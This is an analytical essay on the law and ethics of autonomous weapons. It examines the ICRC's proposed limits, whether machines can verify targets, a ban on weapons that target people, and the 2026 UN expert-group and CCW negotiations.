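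"Appropriate" is a weak standard because two armies can use the same weapon in very different ways and both claim to meet it. The ICRC accepts that a rigorous national review of a new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants. It still asks for a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires, and their disagreement over the word "specific" supports its point.

### Whether a machine can verify a target

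The duty to "do everything feasible to verify" a target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) asks how anyone can fulfil this duty when a machine selects the target. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the information and the legal decision refer to.

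The duty concerns the actual object. A person can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Danish and Norwegian military manuals likewise say that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty.

The Israeli Harpy flies to a set area, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile radars and dives onto a match. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how certain a match must be. The Harpy then selects the particular radar to attack. A weapon that recognises vehicles from learned images would take over more of the targeting work from people, because the features it has learned are only proxies for the facts that matter in law.

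Sari concludes that users cannot fully verify a target at activation because there is no specific object to verify yet. If only people may make legal assessments, as the ICRC holds, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not say that. Sari would therefore drop the ban on delegation. An army could leave all four tasks to a machine if the machine can verify targets with no more doubt than the law allows, and if the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Where people could feasibly verify with more confidence, they would have to take part, other things being equal. People would remain legally responsible throughout.

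The same reasoning applies to proportionality, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm of a strike without knowing the target and its surroundings. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though current AI does this poorly. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would make it much less useful.

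Article 36 rejected this kind of delegation in 2019, writing that human legal responsibility would erode if people assumed a machine would later tell combatants from civilians. Sari would reply that the treaty states who bears the duty but not how they must perform it. This is persuasive if we consider only the treaty's wording.

The argument that the ICRC's position would outlaw every autonomous weapon is less convincing. If a commander has established that the only vehicles in a closed valley are enemy tanks, she has in effect verified whichever one the weapon strikes, even without knowing which it will be. The ICRC's limits are meant to create situations like this. If a civilian lorry can enter the valley, the limits have failed, and the user depends on the machine to tell the lorry from a tank.

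Whether a machine could do that well enough is hard to settle, partly because states have not agreed on how much certainty the law requires. The same weapon could meet one state's standard and fail another's. According to Sari, Britain's manual gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway's test is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France's manual requires "reasonable certainty".

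### Precision and the choice of comparison

Supporters often argue that autonomous weapons can be more precise. Britain told the GGE in March 2019 that new technology offered "lower-yield and higher-precision" options for fighting in cities. Article 36 itself lists more precise strikes and strikes with less force among the perceived military advantages of target profiles.

The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, not that such weapons miss more often. This lack of knowledge creates legal difficulties that are absent or smaller when a person applies force to a chosen target at a chosen time and place. Precision does not remove these difficulties, because it helps only once the weapon has selected the right target.

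The ICRC is right to compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons, rather than machines with people, because the law binds the user in both cases. But its comparison assumes that the user could have chosen a specific target. If she knows only that the enemy's guns are somewhere in a wood, her alternative to an autonomous weapon may be to shell the whole wood.

Some invented figures show how much the comparison matters. Suppose a large bomb always hits the vehicle a pilot has chosen, but kills three bystanders on average. A small autonomous munition harms no bystanders, but one strike in ten hits a civilian vehicle and kills the four people inside. The autonomous munition then kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, against three for the bomb. But if a person could aim the same small munition at a chosen vehicle, the figure might fall close to zero, because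 the benefit of the smaller warhead does not depend on letting the weapon select the target.

The humanitarian case for autonomous selection is therefore strongest where nobody can choose the target in time and the alternative is heavier or less discriminating fire, such as a bomb. Even then, causing fewer deaths on average does not make an attack lawful. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate, however many people the bomb would have killed. That reading of the law is defensible, but it could lead an army to use the bomb instead, so long as the deaths it causes are not "excessive".

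### When software proposes and a person approves

The ICRC's definition excludes software that only advises people, so a weapon does not count as autonomous if software finds the target and a person approves the strike. Sari's example is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly suggests targets to analysts after combining intelligence from several sources and checking, for instance, whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address.

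Such software can make the same kind of mistake as an autonomous weapon, because it too may treat a pattern in data as a sign of a military target, but a person has a chance to catch the error. How much this protects civilians depends on how long she has and whether she sees any evidence besides the software's output. Sari notes the objection that a system could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves its proposals, even if she does so without scrutiny.

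The GGE's draft of June 2026 has a similar boundary. It excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A column of tanks that a commander has located is clearly such a group. If "every tank in this province" also counted, the exclusion would cover many of the weapons the draft is meant to regulate. The draft also says that a system can still be autonomous when people have set the characteristics of its targets in advance, which points against that reading.

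In March 2026, Article 36 called for a halt to AI target recommendations. The halt would cover systems that the ICRC's proposed treaty does not restrict. Under the ICRC's proposals, an army could not let a weapon strike trucks in a city on the basis of a profile, but it could let software search for the same trucks with the same profile if an officer approved each strike. Existing law would still require the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, but none of the proposed limits on target type, area or the presence of civilians would apply.

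## The proposed ban on targeting people, and how states have responded

The ICRC would let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks and warships within limits, but it wants states to ban their use against people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed a clause against weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The clause also covers any other weapon whose target profile represents people. Article 36 argued for such a ban in 2019. The legal argument for the ban is that these weapons would often kill people whom the law protects. There is also an ethical argument, which would still apply if the weapons never made a mistake.

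### Surrender, wounds and motive

Under IHL, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. IHL also protects soldiers who are hors de combat, or out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could produce much the same sensor readings.

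States have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to talk. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to get medical care, and a sensor could easily register that movement as an advance.

Civilians are often hard to judge because their legal protection can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money keeps that protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is doing so. Sensor readings cannot distinguish the two cases. Soldiers also find such judgements hard, as the ICRC accepts, but they can sometimes ask, wait or look for other signs.

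A commander who uses an autonomous weapon against tanks can reduce her uncertainty about what it will hit by choosing where and when to use it. This helps much less when the targets are people, because the weapon's first strike may wound a soldier too badly to fight, which would make it unlawful for the second strike to hit him. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It wants a treaty because it does not go so far as to say that existing law already forbids every such weapon.

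The risk of striking people who are hors de combat grows with the number of weapons. Suppose a first wave of drones kills five soldiers in a group of thirty and disables ten. If a second wave strikes the survivors at random, two in five of its strikes will hit a disabled soldier. A profile that required movement would exclude the unconscious but not those crawling to an aid post. The ICRC argues that using such weapons in swarms could amount to denial of quarter, the forbidden practice of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

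### Killing by category

In its 2019 note, Article 36 argued on ethical grounds that people should kill only for a reason and with an understanding of what the act means. A person deciding whether to attack can decline, even when the target is lawful. If a weapon fires at whatever matches its profile, nobody can make that choice when a particular victim appears, or later explain to the family why that person died.

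Artillery is an awkward case for this argument, because a gunner who shells a trench does not consider the individual men in it either. He does decide that force should land on that trench at that time, but for the men the difference is small. The law of war also lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of their status, without weighing what each one has done, although lawyers dispute whether they must capture rather than kill an enemy when they safely can. The law allows mercy towards a lawful target but does not require it. The ethical argument is therefore a reason to make a new rule, but a weak basis for claiming that the rule already exists.

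Status does not answer the legal argument, though, since a wounded soldier wears the same uniform as a fit one.

Article 36 compares profiles built on sex, age, race or behaviour to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. People approved each of those strikes, yet critics argued that the categories weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". Unlike a fighter who can remove a badge, a man cannot avoid matching a profile of adult males. IHL forbids adverse distinction on grounds such as race, colour, sex and religion.

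Negotiators have dealt with only part of this problem. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) asked states to reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". That wording would not cover an army that deliberately wrote "adult male" into a target profile.

A weaker rule than a full ban would permit target profiles of people only where armies keep civilians out. This would remove most of the problem of motive and much of the problem of sex and age, but it would not protect the wounded or people trying to surrender. Article 36 calls clearing such zones a "work-around" and objects to it. Once an army has cleared a zone, anybody found inside may have to show that they are not a target, even though the law puts the burden on the attacker.

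### The landmine precedent

In 1997 most states agreed to ban mines designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and the ICRC's proposed clause uses the same wording. In effect, those states banned a target profile. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing someone, and mines meant for vehicles, even if the explosive is the same. The ICRC credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of mine victims.

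The ICRC's clause is also wider than the mine treaty because it covers weapons "designed or used" against people. A user would break the rule by setting a drone built to target vehicles to target infantry instead.

The analogy with anti-personnel mines is weak in two ways. A mine can remain active for years and reacts to a child as it does to a soldier, whereas a drone might search one trench for twenty minutes and tell a child from an adult. States also banned mines only after trying restrictions. They agreed on these in 1980, tightened them in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines stay active, and then concluded that they were not enough. There is no comparable record of failed restrictions for autonomous drones.

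The ICRC argues that states need not wait for casualties before restricting a weapon. It cites exploding bullets, which states restricted in 1868, and blinding lasers, which states banned in the 1990s before armies had used them widely. These are good precedents for acting early, but states objected to those weapons mainly because of the injuries they cause, and a drone with an ordinary explosive charge causes the same kinds of injuries as other explosive weapons.

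Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that European states had recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because of threats from Russia. A government that wants mines back to stop invading infantry may well want autonomous weapons for the same purpose.

### Crews, rifles and better sensors

A ban on target profiles of people would still allow autonomous weapons to kill people, because weapons that target tanks also kill their crews. The ICRC has long acknowledged this. The legal argument supports distinguishing between people and objects, because a crew that climbs out of a burning tank no longer matches the profile of a tank, and the weapon will not pursue them. But a crew trying to surrender from inside the tank is no better off than an infantryman trying to surrender to a weapon that targets people. The ethical argument supports the distinction less well, because nobody deliberates about whether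 to kill the crew either. Article 36 concedes that many of its objections also apply to weapons that target objects, and says only that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances that states have yet to define.

Armies could also try to evade a ban by profiling what people carry or ride in. A weapon might look for rifles, and its makers could say that it attacks equipment. The ICRC's second proposed clause, which would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, might not stop this, because the ICRC lists enemy weapons among such objects. The rifle-seeking drone would have to be prohibited under the words "designed or used" in the ban on targeting people. The second clause would rule out motorcycles as targets, since they are not military by nature. Armoured personnel carriers are on the ICRC's list, so a weapon could attack the ten soldiers inside one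 but not the soldier walking beside it. This looks odd, but civilians are far more likely to be on foot than in an armoured carrier.

Better sensors are a more serious challenge to the ban, at least over time. If a machine could recognise surrender and wounds more reliably than a frightened soldier, a ban would lead to more deaths. Article 36 dismisses such hopes as "imaginary techno-fixes", which is fair while the technology is only promised, but the objection would not apply to a system that someone had built and tested. The ICRC also needs evidence for its assertion that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture, because soldiers too shoot surrendering enemies by mistake.

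Testing would be very hard, however. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false matches with civilian vehicles, showing that a weapon fires on fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering soldiers would take about 3,000 realistic test surrenders without an error. Enemy soldiers would also have a strong incentive to copy any gesture that stops the weapon from firing. For now, these problems favour a ban, though states could include a date for reviewing it.

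The ICRC also supports a ban because it expects anti-personnel autonomous weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better recognition would not remove this concern. Under human rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so it would not be enough for a weapon to identify the right person.

### Whether armies already use such weapons

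In its paper of October 2025, reissued in March 2026, the ICRC states that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects rather than persons. It argues that a ban would be most effective before anyone develops anti-personnel versions. Taken literally, the claim about current use conflicts with the ICRC's own definition, which counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because anti-personnel mines are in use, including in Ukraine. The claim can only be about newer weapons that search for people.

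The best-known possible exception comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described attacks on retreating fighters in 2020 and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, among the weapons involved. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had selected a person by itself or killed anyone in that mode. The ICRC cites the report as evidence of a trend towards more offensive weapons and a wider range of targets, but maintains its claim.

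The use of loitering munitions against people in Ukraine is well documented, but there is usually no evidence of whether a person or software selected the target. If an operator picks out a soldier on a screen and software then follows him until impact, the weapon is not autonomous by the ICRC's test, because a person chose the specific target. Video of the strike would look the same if the software had selected the soldier.

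According to SIPRI, Israel has reportedly used AI systems in Gaza to help choose whom or what to attack. The reports do not show that a weapon fired without a person's approval. Campaigners sometimes group such systems with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle".

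There is no firm public proof that a modern autonomous weapon has selected and killed a person. But the ICRC's premise is nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because an assisted strike and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Its definition covers any set of weapons and other components that, working together, can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". Where the ICRC would say "target profile", the report uses the phrase "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", according to the chair's reading in a United Nations transcript.

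The chair also settled a question the June draft had left open. A system falls outside the definition if the people carrying out an attack have determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets from which the system itself chooses what to strike does not count. A weapon set to attack every tank or every armed man in a province is therefore still autonomous.

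States rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function. The definition now depends on what a system can do, which makes it harder to exclude a weapon by calling it anti-vehicle. Sari sees a drawback to this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). He notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. A surveillance sensor might then count as part of a weapon because it could feed data to one, and might need its own legal review.

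The report did much less for the ICRC's three recommendations. The ICRC set out what the July version contained:

| ICRC recommendation | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Banned use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires; separate paragraph on predictability and explainability |
| Ban weapons that target people | No such ban |
| Limit use, including to objects military by nature | Measures for human judgement and control; limit to objects military by nature removed |

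The limit that was dropped had been looser than the one the ICRC suggested. In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS referred to restricting use to "military objects", without the words "by nature". The group also told states in that draft to ensure control over a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

In August the ICRC asked the group to add both of its clauses. In the final week, on 3 September, the chair instead removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because states could not agree on "shall" or "should". He also said he had added clarifications to keep the paragraph on explainability, because some delegations did not accept its terms as agreed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records these exchanges.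 Switzerland called the text that day a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against diluting it further. France could accept it, and stressed that it was not a treaty.

A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In den Bosch presented the adopted elements at the same meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed human control and judgement, a requirement that users be able to understand a weapon's effects, and rules on responsibility, but did not mention a ban on targeting people.

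The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects apparently survived, since on the last evening Türkiye listed its paragraph among those that use the word "must". Türkiye added that such paragraphs only reflect each state's existing obligations. In 2023 the group had similarly concluded that states must not use weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* criticised this as circular. A ban on target profiles of people would avoid this recurring weakness, because a state could not satisfy it merely by declaring its weapon lawful.

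### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The July draft lacked the ICRC's two clauses, but the ICRC still called it "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states supporting negotiations on the basis of the group's text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also treats the final report as a sufficient foundation, although the report does not fully reflect the group's progress.

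In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and decides by majority, voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC counted 163 states in favour. Voting for such a resolution commits a state to little and does not mean that the state accepts a ban on targeting people.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the following month. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, that these weapons had great advantages, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus and keep the work within the CCW, but did not call for a treaty. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally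 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone.

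States now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have left its legal form open. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but attributes the specific objections made on the final night only to Russia. American resistance would be consistent with the US view that existing law permits heavy reliance on autonomous functions.

The decision does not rule out a ban on profiles of people, but any one state can block such a ban. Supporters of the mine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s. They wrote their treaty outside the CCW, without Russia, China or the United States, none of which has joined it.
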